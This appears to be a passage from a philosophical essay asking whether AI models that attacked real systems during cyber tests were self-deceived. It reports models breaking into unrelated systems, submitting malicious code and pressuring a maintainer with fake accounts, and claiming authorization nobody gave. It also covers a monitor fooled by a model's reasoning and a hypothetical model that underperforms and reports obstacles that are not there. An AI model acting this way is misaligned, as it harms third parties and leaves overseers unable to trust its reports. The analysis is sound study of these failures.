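An unreleased model that Anthropic used for research provides similar evidence. After its assigned target shut down, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. In replays where Anthropic told it that it could end a failed exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. So it had been continuing partly because it had no acceptable way to stop. However, the replays didn't measure whether it interpreted the evidence about the internet more fairly once it was free to quit.

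When a questioner pointed out that this model had accepted the signs of a simulation and explained away the signs against one, all of its responses conceded at least some bias, and 28 percent also changed the model's conclusion. That is more than most self-deceivers would do, but the question contained the accusation, and models often adopt answers that a user suggests. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23 percent of the time when Anthropic asked right after the decisive step. An observer can't treat the first model's admissions as proof of self-deception or Mythos 5's denials as a defense against the charge.

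Some of Anthropic's evidence counts against Baum's prediction. If rewards favored biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common during training, but the share of Mythos 5's training episodes that a classifier flagged for it fell from 3.4 percent early on to 2.0 percent near the end. But the classifier might have missed more persuasive cases. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it concluded from the chain of thought that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, which shows that access to a subject's reasoning can make an observer's judgment worse.

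### What the false belief caused

Mele's causal condition is that biased treatment of the evidence produced the belief. Whether the belief then produced the action is a separate question, but it matters to anyone who cites self-deception to explain what a model did.

For the unreleased model, the answer seems to be yes. Near the end of the incident, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the next ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs. It stopped every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. The statement about p clearly affected what the model did next, but because Anthropic wrote it, this doesn't show how the model came to its own conclusion in the original run.

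Mythos 5 was different. When Anthropic made the evidence that the internet was real more obvious just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an explicit line saying that the connection was to the live internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays.

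This could be recklessness without self-deception. If a driver thinks there is a small chance that a child is behind his car and reverses without looking, we can explain what he does without attributing a false belief to him. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated, and in only 7 percent did it stop or do less. The withdrawals look like rationalization, but the low rate of stopping suggests that the admission hadn't been restraining it.

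In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 did not believe p. It attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic asked, it said 89 percent of the time that the company was real, but 75 percent of the time that it had authorization to enter the company's system. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, whereas a notice forbidding access reduced how often it contacted the system at all from about 69 to 23 percent of the time. So the false belief that mattered was that it had permission. It had hardly considered the question, and when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Its case looks more like that of the woman who planned a picnic without checking the forecast than like Sam's.

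The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the causal role of such beliefs in a separate incident. During a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, as AISI describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No harm resulted. This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its first report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognized that its targets were real people.

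Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the run from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue, with another program imitating the outside world, or asked it about the maintainer. With about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

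On the simplest reading, the attack didn't depend on the belief that the maintainer was simulated. An instruction had much more effect than information about who would suffer. A smoker who deceives himself about the risks of smoking might still smoke if he accepted them. If Mythos 5 was like that smoker, it might have been self-deceived, but ending the self-deception would not have prevented the attack.

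The replays don't quite establish this, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and a question can make a model consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. So the copy that attacked may not have believed that the maintainer was real, even though another copy that read the same summary said so when asked. For the same reason, the results don't show that one subject held two contradictory beliefs at once, which Gur and Sackeim's definition requires.

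The replays show that the belief wasn't necessary for an attack under the changed conditions, but it may still have mattered in the original incident. Mythos 5 might have gone ahead then because it thought the maintainer was simulated, while being disposed to find another reason if that one failed. Mele's causal condition could hold in either case, even if the belief made no difference to anything the model did.

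Järviniemi and colleagues have evidence about how the belief arose. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have that file too. All the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing its task.

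The comparison between models is convincing evidence against plain incompetence as the explanation. The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence of a motive, because a habit of assuming that situations are simulated would also produce errors in only one direction. Researchers who know that the maintainer was real may also notice bad arguments for the false conclusion more readily than bad arguments for the true one. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about the role of training as relatively indirect.

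### Belief under the assumption

The case so far assumes that Mythos 5 believed what it reported. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

Some of Anthropic's later tests give reasons for doubt. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Evidence about the internet doesn't depend on who is reading, so the model may have fitted some of its reports to the reader. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's text explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool produced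 a description suggesting that it was real. These descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

If these signs are right, Mythos 5 may have been closer to lying than to Mele's kind of self-deception, or to Audi's, in which someone sincerely says p while unconsciously believing not-p. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. An observer who drops the assumption must therefore decide whether the model was lying before applying Mele's conditions, and this is harder because some replays changed the model's answers without changing its actions.

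### Reports of obstacles

The same question arises when a model reports that something prevented it from finishing a task. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of a set of coding tasks when testers present them as routine work, but only 20 percent of closely matched tasks when testers present them as part of a project about which it has expressed ethical doubts. In the second set, it sometimes abandons working solutions and reports obstacles that nobody else can find.

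The framing is the main difference between the two sets, so ordinary incompetence doesn't explain the gap. Incompetence can still explain many individual failures, since the model also fails 70 percent of the tasks that testers present as routine. If the model reports that a missing tool prevented it from finishing, it may simply be wrong about the tool.

The model would be lying if it knew that it could finish and said that it couldn't. It might be self-deceived if its reluctance led it to stop looking for the tool too soon, and so to believe falsely that there wasn't one. Its ethical doubts could be a motive for either. Poor work might not involve a false belief if the model just made less effort and didn't report it.

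If a model abandons a working solution and then reports that nothing worked, that points toward lying, because the record shows that it had seen the solution succeed. In a less obvious case, where the model reports that a missing tool was an insurmountable obstacle, testers could give it a task that lacks the same tool but raises no ethical doubts. If it found a workaround there, lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation for its earlier report. To distinguish a lie from self-deception, testers would then need to know whether the model had recognized the workaround in the original task before reporting that there was none. Its chain of thought might not show this, because models don't always write down what influenced their answers.
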